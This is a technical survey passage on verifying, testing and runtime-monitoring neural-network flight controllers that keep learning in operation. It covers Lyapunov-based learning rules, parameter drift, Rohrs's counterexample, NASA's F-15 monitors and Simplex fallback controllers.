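A proof can be reused after an update if it covers a range of weights from the start. If w is the controller's last weight, the command is x1 − x2 when h3 is inactive and (1 + w)·x1 − (1 − w)·x2 − w when it is active. Both formulas stay within the range from −1 to 1 for any w from 0 to 1, so a single proof covers every update that keeps w between 0 and 1. Ladner and colleagues cite two papers in which Zubair, Johnson and colleagues verify networks against such changes in the weights. The method becomes harder to apply as more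 weights vary. If the weight from x1 to h1 and the weight from h1 to the command could both rise by 10%, the command at (1, 0) could reach 1.21, above the limit of 1, so no proof would exist for that range of weights.

A verifier can also reuse its list of cases for the new network. With w = 0.6, the old split on h3 still proves the case in which h3 is inactive. In the other case, the linear bound is now 1.1, which is too loose, but also splitting on h1 and h2 brings it back to 1. The verifier doesn't have to search for the useful splits again, but this saves time only when the new network resembles the old one.

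In a closed loop, a proof can remain valid after small updates if the barrier function has a margin. Suppose learning changes the simple aircraft's commands by at most d. An error of size 0.1 then becomes at most 0.05 + 0.5·d after one step, which is within 0.1 if d is at most 0.1. The pitch rate therefore stays between 0.3 and 0.5 after any such update, without a new proof. But the limit applies to the total change since the original proof. If every update moved the commands by 0.001 in the same direction, a controller with 80 updates a second would reach the limit in 1.25 seconds.

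## Testing and proving the learning rule of a controller that keeps learning

Whether an online-learning controller stays within such a margin depends on its learning rule, its starting weights and the data it receives in flight. A verifier therefore has to examine the rule together with every sequence of data the controller might receive.

### Tests that include a history

Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, write the requirement as

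for every D in Scope: P1(D) ⇒ P2(M_D)

D is a sequence of training data, Scope is the set of all sequences the learning program might meet, and M_D is the model it builds from D. The claim is that for every D in Scope, if D has property P1, then M_D has property P2. For example, if a robot learns its way around from sample routes and none of them uses a certain corridor (P1), the robot should not go through that corridor (P2). Testers try to disprove the claim by finding one sequence that satisfies P1 but produces a model without P2.

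Demougeot and colleagues divide each test into a learning phase, in which the program receives a chosen sequence of inputs, and an evaluation phase, which checks the resulting model. The phases can also alternate. Cross-validation, the usual check on a trained model, sets aside part of the data for testing, but it can't show how a particular sequence affects the model.

They tried this on OCE, a research program that assembles small applications from whatever software components are near a user. OCE learns during use from whether the user accepts, changes or rejects each application it proposes, though it is not a controller. Because it tries random alternatives about 10% of the time, they ran each scenario 100 times.

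| What OCE experienced | What it should propose next | Correct proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The user preferred voice input, which then disappeared and came back | Voice input | About 90% |
| The user paired a keyboard with the room's speaker, and a phone's virtual keyboard with the phone's speaker; the virtual keyboard then disappeared | The keyboard with the room's speaker | About 10% |
| The user moved through three rooms and returned the next day, when a few devices had changed | The user's favourite set-up in each room | About 90% |

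Random exploration explains the failures in the first and third rows and the successes in the second, where OCE had learned the wrong pairing and proposed the right one only by chance. A tester who ran that scenario once would have had about a one-in-ten chance of missing the fault.

The wider test campaign found several defects, which OCE's developers corrected. But experts had to write every scenario by hand, and Demougeot and colleagues let the tester judge whether the scenarios cover the scope.

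### A surface that sticks and comes free

The same form works for a controller. Let e be the pitch-rate error of the simple aircraft from earlier sections, and suppose a stuck tail surface pushes the nose like a constant extra command w. The controller has one weight, ŵ, which is its estimate of that push. At each cycle:

u = −e − ŵ

next e = e + 0.5·(u + w)

next ŵ = ŵ + g·e

The number g sets how fast the controller learns. The history D is calm flight, then a stuck surface, then recovery when the surface comes free. P1 limits the push w to 0.2. P2 requires the error to stay within 2 degrees per second (0.2 on the controller's scale) and to be below 0.1 degrees per second one second after the last change.

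In calm flight both e and ŵ are zero. When the surface sticks with w = 0.2, a controller that didn't learn would settle at an error of 2 degrees per second. With slow learning (g = 0.1) the error peaks at 1.7 and is below 0.1 after 26 cycles, about a third of a second. With fast learning (g = 0.8) it peaks at 1.5 but takes up to 54 cycles to settle. Both rules pass this part of the test.

When the surface then comes free, the learned correction of 0.2 is wrong, so the nose swings just as far the other way. A test that stopped once the controller had adapted would miss this second swing. Both rules still pass if the surface was stuck for a few seconds, but the table shows what happens if it comes free after five cycles.

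| Cycles since the surface stuck | Fast rule, surface stays stuck | Fast rule, free after 5 cycles | Slow rule, free after 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| 7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −1.0 | −2.3 | −0.5 |

The errors are in degrees per second. The fast rule exceeds the limit because the surface comes free just as the controller is overcorrecting. If the surface comes free after ten cycles instead, the error never exceeds 1.5. If it comes free after five cycles and sticks again five cycles later, the error reaches 3.6.

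Bad data can do more damage than a real fault. Suppose the gyroscope freezes while it shows an error of 0.5 degrees per second. The fast rule adds 0.04 to ŵ every cycle, and after 25 cycles the correction alone commands the full travel of the tail. The slow rule takes 200 cycles, or 2.5 seconds, to do the same. Either P1 must exclude frozen sensors, and another part of the aircraft must detect them, or P2 must require learning to stop in time.

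### Coverage of data histories

A tester can measure coverage of histories much as earlier sections measured coverage of operating conditions. The things to vary include the order of events, how long each one lasts, repeated faults, poor data, and returns to conditions that the controller learned long ago. One possible score is

HC(T) = (combinations of event, next event and duration that occur in T) / (all such combinations)

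where the duration is that of the first event. Take five events: calm flight, turbulence, a stuck left surface, a stuck right surface and a loss of gyroscope data. Each can follow any of the others, which makes 20 ordered pairs, and four classes of duration make 80 combinations. A single history of 21 events can contain all 20 pairs, so four long histories, one for each duration, are enough for full coverage.

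When a test with such a long history fails, any of the earlier events may be the cause, so the tester has to shorten the history step by step to find which ones mattered. Short histories that start from the original weights are easier to diagnose but contain less accumulated learning, so a test plan needs both kinds.

Like any score based on bins, this one also treats different values in the same bin as equivalent. Five cycles and ten cycles would probably fall in the same bin, since both last about a tenth of a second, but only the five-cycle case exposes the fault in the fast rule. A falsification tool can help by searching over exact durations to minimise the margin, which in the example is 0.5 degrees per second when the surface stays stuck and −0.7 when it comes free after five cycles.

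Testers need a separate pass criterion for forgetting. They measure the controller's performance in one condition, let it learn in another, then measure its performance in the first again. The one-weight controller cannot avoid forgetting, because it stores everything it learns in a single number. Demougeot and colleagues cite Biagiola and Tonella's work on reinforcement learning, which measures both how well a system adapts to changed conditions and whether its older abilities get worse.

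### Which guarantees survive further learning

No set of tests can cover every history a controller might learn from, so researchers have also looked for claims that hold whatever data comes next. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) proposed a framework for this in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*. It is based on refinement, the relation that Sheldon and Mili also use to record verification results.

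Suppose a controller has learned from data K. Many different networks might be consistent with K, depending on the starting weights and the details of training. Let R_K be the specification that allows, for each input, any output that one of those networks could give. If R_K refines the requirement R, the controller meets R whichever of those networks it contains. Learning then preserves earlier guarantees if the specification after new data always refines the one before:

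R_(K and new data) ⊒ R_K

For example, suppose a network learns a correction that depends on speed, scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose it reproduces every stored data point exactly, and the correction never changes by more than the speed does. After the network learns a correction of 0.1 at speed 0.2, its correction at speed 0.3 must lie between 0 and 0.2. If it then learns a correction of 0.2 at speed 0.4, the range at speed 0.3 narrows to between 0.1 and 0.2. Anything true of every value in the wider range is also true of every value in the narrower one.

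By contrast, each update in ordinary online learning can worsen the fit to older data. In a multilayer perceptron, the standard layered network, changing one weight can alter the output almost everywhere. In a radial basis function network, each neuron responds mainly to inputs near its centre, so most updates have local effects. A proof of preservation is therefore more plausible for a radial basis function network.

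If a control surface jams and the right correction at speed 0.2 changes to 0.6, a controller that adapts to damage has to abandon the old data point and every guarantee that depended on it. A verifier can reasonably require such a controller to preserve a few safety limits, such as |u| ≤ 1, that should hold with or without damage, but not everything it has learned.

Mili and colleagues described their results on neural networks as preliminary. Liu, Cukic and colleagues, from the same group, later reported in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (2006) that the earlier formal work had suggested that learning data strongly affect behaviour. They saw this, and the impossibility of listing every condition in advance, as reasons to rely on continual monitoring.

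### A proof that covers every history of an ideal plant

Control theorists took a different route. They chose the learning rule so that a stability proof would come with it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, a 2021 survey, traces their field over seven decades. The simplest version of the argument takes only a few lines. The plant is

ẋ = θ*·φ(x) + u

Here x is the error and ẋ is its rate of change. The function φ is known, but the constant θ* is not. The controller and its learning rule are

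u = −k·x − θ̂·φ(x)

θ̂̇ = γ·x·φ(x)

where θ̂ is the estimate of θ*, the positive number k sets the strength of ordinary feedback, and the positive number γ sets the speed of learning. If φ(x) = 1, then θ* is the push of a stuck surface, and this is a continuous-time version of the one-weight controller. For a network that adjusts only its last layer, φ(x) becomes the list of neuron outputs and θ̂ the list of weights on them. The second F-15 design's rule has this general shape, with an additional damping term.

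The Lyapunov function has one term for the error and one for the mistake in the weight:

V = x²/2 + (θ̂ − θ*)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

V̇ = x·ẋ + (θ̂ − θ*)·θ̂̇/γ

= x·(θ*·φ(x) − k·x − θ̂·φ(x)) + (θ̂ − θ*)·x·φ(x)

= −k·x² − (θ̂ − θ*)·x·φ(x) + (θ̂ − θ*)·x·φ(x)

= −k·x²

The designer chose the learning rule so that the last two terms in the third line cancel, and this does not require knowing θ*.

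V therefore never rises, so neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit. The total of x² over all time is at most V(0)/k, where V(0) is the starting value of V. If φ is continuous, this bound forces x towards zero. The weight doesn't have to reach θ*, because learning stops once the error is zero.

In the form used by Demougeot and colleagues, P1 is the condition that the data come from this plant with a constant θ*, and P2 is the conclusion that the error stays bounded and goes to zero. The proof covers every history that meets P1, which no number of tests could do, but P1 is a strong condition. If the error starts at zero and θ* is 0.2, the proof limits the error to 0.2/√γ, so faster learning gives a tighter bound. However, the sampled version of this loop, which updates 80 times a second, becomes unstable when g exceeds 1.

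The proof also has to start again whenever θ* changes. When the surface in the table came free after five cycles, the fast rule had already raised ŵ to 0.36. The correct value was now zero, so the weight was off by 0.36, compared with 0.2 after a fresh fault. V contains the square of this error, so its weight term was more than three times as large. A claim about repeated faults needs an extra assumption about how often they happen.

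### Why weights drift

Add a disturbance d to the plant, such as a gust or the part of the aerodynamics that the network can't represent, and suppose its size never exceeds D. Then

V̇ = −k·x² + x·d

This is certain to be negative only when |x| is greater than D/k. When the error is smaller, V may rise, and the formula puts no limit on how much the weight term can grow.

The learned parameter θ̂ can grow forever. With φ(x) = x, θ* = 0, k = 1, γ = 1 and a constant disturbance of 1, the plant follows ẋ = −(1 + θ̂)·x + 1, so the error stays close to 1/(1 + θ̂). Since θ̂ grows at a rate of x², the total gain 1 + θ̂ grows roughly as the cube root of 3t. It reaches 10 after about five and a half minutes and 20 after about 44 minutes. Over that time the error falls from 1 to 0.05, so the controller appears to be improving. If the real plant has a small lag that makes it unstable at gains above 20,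 it fails after about 44 minutes, and a half-hour test would not reveal the problem. If the disturbance is halved, the gain takes four times as long to reach 20.

One remedy, called sigma modification, adds a leak that pulls the weight back towards zero:

θ̂̇ = γ·(x·φ(x) − σ·θ̂)

With this rule, V satisfies

V̇ ≤ −min(k, γσ)·V + σ·θ*²/2 + D²/(2k)

so V falls whenever it is large enough for the first term to outweigh the other two. In the drifting example with σ = 0.01, the weight stops at 4 and the error at 0.2. The inequality guarantees much less than that. It allows V to settle as high as 50, which corresponds to an error of 10.

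The leak pulls on the weight even when the weight is right, which leaves a small permanent error. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that the size of the remaining error depends on θ*, so engineers can't know it in advance. The leak also makes the controller lose what it has learned. If γσ is 0.01 per second, five minutes of calm flight erase 95% of a learned correction.

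Another remedy, projection, limits the size of the weight to θmax by cancelling any part of an update that would carry the weight past that limit. If θ* is within the limit, projection never makes V rise faster than it would without it. V then never exceeds D²/(2k²) + 2·θmax²/γ, unless it started higher.

With projection, some of the proofs for fixed weights still apply while the controller keeps learning. If projection holds the three-neuron controller's last weight between 0 and 1, the range that the earlier proof covers, then |u| ≤ 1 for every history of data, including those with frozen sensors.

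Choosing the limit is the hard part. If it is too low, the controller can't learn the correction that severe damage requires, and if it is too high, it may permit unstable gains. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit. It suggests running the controller several times without projection to see how far its parameters move. That may be acceptable on a test stand, but an aircraft would need a trustworthy simulator first.

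### Rohrs's counterexample

The drifting example could fail only with an unmodelled lag, but every physical machine has such lags, for instance in its actuators. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that they could make the adaptive controllers of the time unstable. Stability proofs for those controllers assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between a command and its effect.

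Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that the designer believes to have one lag, but which also has two faster ones. A standard adaptive controller adjusted two gains. Five of their simulations show the pattern:

| Reference signal | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2·sin(8t) | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(16.1t) | Unstable |
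| 2 | 0.5·sin(8t) | Output seems to settle, but a gain drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles for a long time, then the loop becomes unstable |

The learning rule multiplies the error by another signal from the loop and adds up the products over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, because the square of a sine averages one half. The sum then keeps growing. At 16.1 radians per second, the extra lags delay the plant's response by half a cycle, so the growing correction has the wrong sign when it arrives and amplifies the error. At other frequencies, the gains drift until they are too large for the plant.

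A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, the same relation as in the one-weight example. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence and should consider them only where a safeguard, such as a switch to a known stable controller, could guarantee safety.

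In a reply that the journal printed after the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant reference signal contains enough information to determine only one gain. When the controller adjusts two, a line of gain pairs fits the data equally well, and disturbances push the gains along it. Åström summed up the solution as "don't fit a model to bad data". The reference signal should vary enough to determine every gain, a condition called persistent excitation, and do so at frequencies low enough for the model to be accurate. If it doesn't vary enough, the controller can add small test movements or stop learning.

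Rohrs and colleagues had already noted the limits of this cure. Their destabilising inputs met the usual definition of sufficient excitation, and the modelling error that a well-excited controller can tolerate may be extremely small. The disagreement matters for aircraft because a pilot in level cruise gives an almost constant reference signal for hours, and continual test movements reduce comfort and use fuel. Stopping the learning is easier to accept than adding these movements. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) supported the main criticism, noting that small unmodelled time constants can destroy the mathematical property on which the older proofs relied.

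In a later reply, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) use projection, which keeps the adjustable gain within a set limit. They prove that a controller with one such gain keeps every signal bounded, for any bounded reference signal and a specified class of unmodelled lags. For Rohrs's plant, the loop is stable at a constant gain only if that gain is below about 17.03, and they set the limit at 16.7. In simulation with the first reference signal from the table, the gain drifted to its limit in 1,377.5 seconds, and every signal stayed bounded after that. When they removed the limit, the loop became unstable.

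Boundedness is a weak guarantee on its own. With a constant reference of 10, the limited controller kept repeating the same oscillation instead of settling. The constants that Hussain and colleagues report imply that the proved bound on the plant's state is more than 20 million times the largest reference value, while the error in their run with sin(8t) stayed below 1. The theorem rules out unbounded growth, but a requirement such as "within 2 degrees per second" still needs tests or a tighter calculation. Choosing 16.7 also required knowledge of the supposedly unmodelled lags.

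### Drift on real hardware

Rohrs's plant has since become a standard test for new methods, including retrospective cost adaptive control. At each step, this method finds the controller settings that would have worked best on the data so far. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* shows that it stabilises the plant and makes it follow a sinusoidal command. But the method's parameters can drift on other machines. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, used it to reduce the vibration of a flexible beam, both in simulation and on a real beam. The vibration fell at first, but once it was small, the sensor signal contained little information for learning, so the parameters drifted and the vibration got worse again.

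Their remedy is to stop learning once performance has been good for long enough. The program keeps a running average r of the vibration z:

next r² = c·r² + (1 − c)·z²

With c = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 99 readings. The controller updates its parameters only while r is at or above a threshold. An older remedy, the dead zone, uses only the present error, so it can halt learning each time a large oscillation passes through zero. With the running average, the parameters stayed bounded and the beam stayed quiet.

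This is evidence from hardware that drift happens and that a simple rule can prevent it, but one beam with a steady vibration is much simpler than a damaged aircraft. The rule's threshold must also be above the level that noise and remaining disturbances produce, or learning will never stop. Once the weights are frozen, a verifier can at least treat the controller as fixed until learning starts again.

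### Deep networks that learn in use

The Lyapunov proof above works because the command is linear in the adjustable weight. In a deep network, weights in the early layers affect the output through every later layer, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) notes that most deep networks in controllers therefore keep fixed weights after offline training, and that these designs lack formal stability guarantees.

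Recent work replaces φ(x) with Φ′, the rate at which the network's output changes as each weight changes. A typical update rule, from *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024), is

θ̂̇ = proj(γ·Φ′ᵀ·e − γσ·θ̂)

where e is the tracking error, the second term is the leak from sigma modification and "proj" is projection. The superscript ᵀ only arranges the numbers for multiplication. Treating the network as linear in its weights leaves an approximation error, which the proof handles much like a disturbance. Projection helps here because the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their ideal values.

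*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) addresses the problem that Åström raised. Its learning rules also use stored data points, so the controller can keep learning the right weights without a constantly varying signal. Stored data should reduce forgetting too, but after a control surface jams, the old points no longer describe the aircraft, so the designer needs a rule for deleting them.

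*LyLA-Therm* adds random changes to the weights so that the network can explore, and reduces them as learning progresses. It proves that the tracking and weight errors are ultimately bounded in probability, meaning roughly that, with at least a stated probability, they end up within a fixed distance of zero and stay there. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends this line of work to transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

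These guarantees are theorems about model plants, and an assessor would have to check each assumption for a real machine. The most important number, the bound on the final error, usually depends on how well an ideal network could fit the unknown dynamics and how large its weights would be, and nobody knows either for damage that hasn't happened yet. Simulations can show that typical errors are much smaller than the bound, as they did for Hussain and colleagues, but only for the cases simulated.

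### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning during operation is harder to prove safe than a Lyapunov-based learning rule, which is derived from the same function V that the proof uses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to raise a score, and the controller may have to try a bad command to find out that it is bad.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) pairs a learned controller with a certificate (a function such as V or B from the previous section) and repairs both when monitoring detects problems during a run. Tests on two control tasks support the method. Such repairs can remove failures that the monitor has detected, but each repaired pair still needs a new proof.

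Another approach restricts the commands the network may try, instead of proving the learning rule. Suppose the simple aircraft must keep its error within 1 degree per second, or 0.1 on the controller's scale, and a stuck surface may push with any w from 0 to 0.2. The next error is e + 0.5·(u + w). If e is 0.05, any command u from −0.3 to −0.1 keeps the next error within the limit, whatever w is. A similar range exists for every error within the limit, so a small program can let the network try any command inside the range and clip those outside it.

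The aircraft then stays within its limit for every history of data and every learning rule, as long as the gyroscope and the model of the aircraft are accurate. If the surface pushes with 0.3 instead of 0.2, a permitted command can raise the error from 1 to 1.5 degrees per second.

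## Monitoring a controller while it learns, and falling back when it fails

Nobody can guarantee before take-off that the gyroscope will stay accurate or that a stuck control surface will push no harder than the designer assumed. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the controller during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. In the early 2000s, researchers at West Virginia University and NASA built several monitors for the F-15 system. Some check the network's input, some check its learning, and others check its output.

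### Unfamiliar data

A novelty detector raises an alarm when incoming data are unlike normal flight data. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues used support vector data description (SVDD) for this in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. SVDD fits the smallest possible sphere around a set of normal data points and flags any new point outside it, so it needs no examples of failures.

Flight data seldom fill a neat sphere, so SVDD works with a measure of similarity, K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²). This is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by s. The detector accepts a new point z if

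1 − 2·Σ α_i·K(z, x_i) + Σ_i Σ_j α_i·α_j·K(x_i, x_j) ≤ R²

where the x_i are the normal points, R is the radius of the sphere, and the weights α_i add up to 1. Most of the α_i are zero, so only the points on the boundary count.

Suppose normal flight has produced two readings, 0 and 1, so each has a weight of 0.5. With s = 1, R² is 0.32. The left side is 0.13 for a reading of 0.5, which the detector accepts, and 1.30 for a reading of 2, which it rejects. With s = 0.3, R² rises to 0.5, but the left side for a reading of 0.5 rises to 1.38, so the detector rejects a reading halfway between two normal ones. The number of false alarms depends heavily on settings such as s, and Liu and colleagues warn that alarm thresholds need sufficient testing in each application.

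Their F-15 simulator produced 20 data points a second. Each point combined sensor readings, such as speed and altitude, with three of the differences between the pre-trained network's coefficients and those estimated in flight. They fitted the boundary to 800 points from 40 seconds of normal flight, then simulated two failures, each at the 100th point of a ten-second run. In one, the left tail surface stuck at 3 degrees. In the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron, the wing surface that controls roll. In both runs, the novelty score was highest after the failure. The points from the damaged aileron lay further outside the boundary than those from the stuck tail surface.

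Liu and colleagues give no rate of false alarms or missed failures, and two failures would be too few to estimate a rate. All the normal data came from a single 40-second run, so a routine climb to another altitude might differ from that data as much as a fault would.

Gusts and sensor glitches also produce unfamiliar data. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* distinguishes them from failures by how long the novelty lasts and how strong it is, and keeps the brief disturbances out of the network's training data. Checking how long the novelty lasts delays the alarm. If the rule requires five unfamiliar points in a row and data arrive at 20 points a second, the alarm comes a quarter of a second after the failure.

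Computing the boundary was once too slow for real-time use. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) reduced the number of steps from on the order of n³ to n^(3/2)·log n for n data points. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, this reduces 512 million steps to roughly 200,000. More recently, *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations* (Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues) applied SVDD to the internal outputs of a network with fixed weights. This suits a fixed controller better than a learning one, because learning can change the internal outputs and leave the boundary out of date.

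### Whether the learning settles

An adaptive controller is meant to learn from unfamiliar data, so such data are not necessarily bad. A second kind of monitor therefore checks whether the learning is succeeding.

Liu and colleagues built four such monitors for the Dynamic Cell Structure, the network that stores what it learns as a set of points. Each monitor compares distances within the network with distances in the training data and produces one number, which should fall towards zero as the network learns to represent the data. One simple measure of this kind is the average distance from each data point to the nearest stored point. If the network has stored points at speeds of 0.2 and 0.6, data at 0.25 and 0.55 give an average of 0.05. If new data suddenly arrive at 1.0, the average distance for those data is 0.4, and it falls as learning moves a stored point towards them.

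They call these functions "Lyapunov-like" because a true Lyapunov function never rises, whereas these jump whenever the data change. A jump alone therefore does not show that the learning is unstable; the warning sign is a value that stays high.

In the simulator, the four values showed no large spikes until the failure occurred. With the stuck tail surface, they returned to near zero after about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer with the damaged aileron. Liu and colleagues point out that the network does not provide the desired correction during this period. The monitors showed immediately that something had happened, but took seconds to show whether the network had compensated for it, which may be too long for an aircraft in flight.

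Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proved that several kinds of network converge within a bounded time, but only when the pattern in the data stays the same. The monitors are for data whose pattern changes. Yerramalla also derived a way to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles a network needs to become stable again. This could help with the timing problem, because a controller could fall back immediately if the predicted recovery were too slow.

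Yerramalla judged the monitors with ROC curves, which show how the share of real problems detected and the rate of false alarms change with the threshold. These curves are more informative than a plot of one successful detection. *Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) calls stability a heuristic measure of reliability. Even a perfect stability monitor would miss a network that settles smoothly on a wrong correction, which can happen if, for example, its gyroscope always reads slightly low.

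These stability monitors also suit only networks that learn from every new reading. They are designed to react to rapid changes from one reading to the next, so they are not effective for networks that collect readings in a buffer and learn from them together. For those networks, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses a measure of confidence in the output.

### How far to trust the output

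The measure, called the validity index, is a confidence interval around each output of the Dynamic Cell Structure, estimated from statistics that the network collects while it adapts. In a simplified version, the interval extends 2·s/√n to either side of the output, where n is the number of data points in a region of flight conditions and s is the typical error there. With s = 0.02, the interval is ±0.004 for 100 data points and ±0.02 for four. An alarm could sound when the interval is wider than the controller can tolerate. In Liu's F-15 experiments, the index correctly indicated a poor fit where data were sparse or the network had not learned enough.

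NASA's Confidence Tool does a similar job for the second F-15 design. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, calculate a band that should contain the correct output with 95% probability, using the network's weights and the history of its training data. The approach is Bayesian, which means that it treats the weights as uncertain quantities and narrows the uncertainty as data arrive. For a network that adds up weighted products, the standard calculation is

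σ² = σ_n² + Bᵀ·P·B

where σ_n is the noise in the data, B is the list of products and P describes the remaining uncertainty in the weights. The band extends 1.96·σ to either side. Suppose there is one product, equal to 1, and the noise is 0.03. If the weight is uncertain by 0.04, σ is 0.05 and the band is about ±0.10. Once learning has reduced that uncertainty to 0.01, the band is ±0.06.

Gupta and Schumann ran the tool on three simulated flights. In normal flight, the network's output was small, and the band widened while the network adapted to a pilot command, then narrowed. In the other two flights, a control surface stuck, at a different angle in each, and the band was much wider. The more severe failure brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the network's output made large oscillations inside a very wide band. Gupta and colleagues also simulated a canard failure at 20,000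 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow before the failure, wide just after it and much narrower during later pilot commands.

Neither experiment included a width that would trigger an alarm, so false alarms and missed failures could not be counted. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the tool's output to stop and restart learning. They list having only two settings to tune as an advantage, but note that the tool cannot be used to distinguish the best set of weights from a local minimum. The 95% figure also depends on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution.

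Johnson, Mühlegg and Szukalski (2015), in *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression*, use recorded data to predict the adaptive controller's output. Their monitor calculates the probability that the difference between the predicted and actual output lies within a set interval. They demonstrated it in an aircraft simulation. The monitor can show that a controller has started to behave differently, but it would pass a controller that has always been wrong.

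### Limits that trip too late

The safety monitors in the F-15's flight computers were much simpler. The network ran on a single processor with no duplicate. NASA's engineers worried most about a hardover, a sudden and lasting command that drives a control surface to its limit. The pilot required that switching off the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

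According to Larson and colleagues, the first monitor switched the network off when speed, angle of attack, acceleration or another quantity left a fixed range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit, even though the aircraft's response was unacceptable. In both cases, the monitor's code did what its designers intended.

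NASA therefore added a "floating limiter", which lets the network's command change freely within a window that slowly follows it. A normal correction stays inside the window. If a hardover pushes the command to the edge, the limiter holds it there, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, conventional control takes over. In the same simulations, this kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

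To check the loads on the airframe, engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserted a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. With a faulty canard setting, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80% with it. But in a few cases with the largest simulated failures, the limiter raised a false alarm and switched the network off within a few control cycles, or during the manoeuvre. The window needed separate settings for before, during and after a failure to be wide enough for a large correction yet narrow enough to stop a hardover.

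### The time available

A monitor is useful only if its alarm leaves enough time to recover. Suppose an aircraft is 2 degrees from a limit and its error is growing by 4 degrees per second, so it will reach the limit in 0.5 seconds. If the monitor needs 20 samples and receives 50 a second, detection takes 0.4 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds to recover.

The fallback cannot instantly stop the error from growing. If it slows the growth at a steady rate a, the error grows by another 4²/(2a) degrees before the growth stops. The table shows how strong the fallback must be if it takes over as soon as the alarm sounds.

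| Samples needed | Detection time | Margin left | Slowing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 s | 1.6° | 5 degrees/s² |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 1.2° | 6.7 degrees/s² |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 0.4° | 20 degrees/s² |
| 24 | 0.48 s | 0.08° | 100 degrees/s² |

A further switching delay of 0.05 seconds would double the requirement in the third row to 40. An assessor should therefore ask for the detection time, the switching delay and the strength of the fallback together, because a good figure for one is of little use without the others.

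Faster detection usually means more false alarms. A monitor that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces 18 false alarms an hour. If the controller fails once in 1,000 hours, there will be 18,000 false alarms for every real failure. To have only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 180 million decisions.

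If errors in successive decisions were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to one in 100 million decisions, or about one false alarm in 560 hours. But a one-second patch of turbulence affects 50 successive decisions, so the errors are not independent and the improvement could be far smaller.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor for supermartingale certificates. Such a certificate is similar to a Lyapunov function for a system with random disturbances, and its value should fall on average instead of at every step. The monitor checks whether it does. If the false-alarm limit is set at 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that the monitor will raise an alarm before the certificate has started to fail, however often it samples. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, and the paper measures the monitor's accuracy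 by experiment.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The usual way to act on an alarm is the Simplex architecture, also called runtime assurance. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in command. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for safely trying out new controllers and updating control software. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

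The switch has to act while the aircraft is still in the safe controller's recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. For the simple aircraft with a stuck surface, the next pitch-rate error is e + 0.5·(u + w), as before, but the push w may now be up to 0.2 in either direction, and the error must stay within 0.2 (2 degrees per second). The safe controller doesn't learn and always uses the command u = −e. The next error is then 0.5·e + 0.5·w, which is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size, so the safe controller can recover from any error within the limit.

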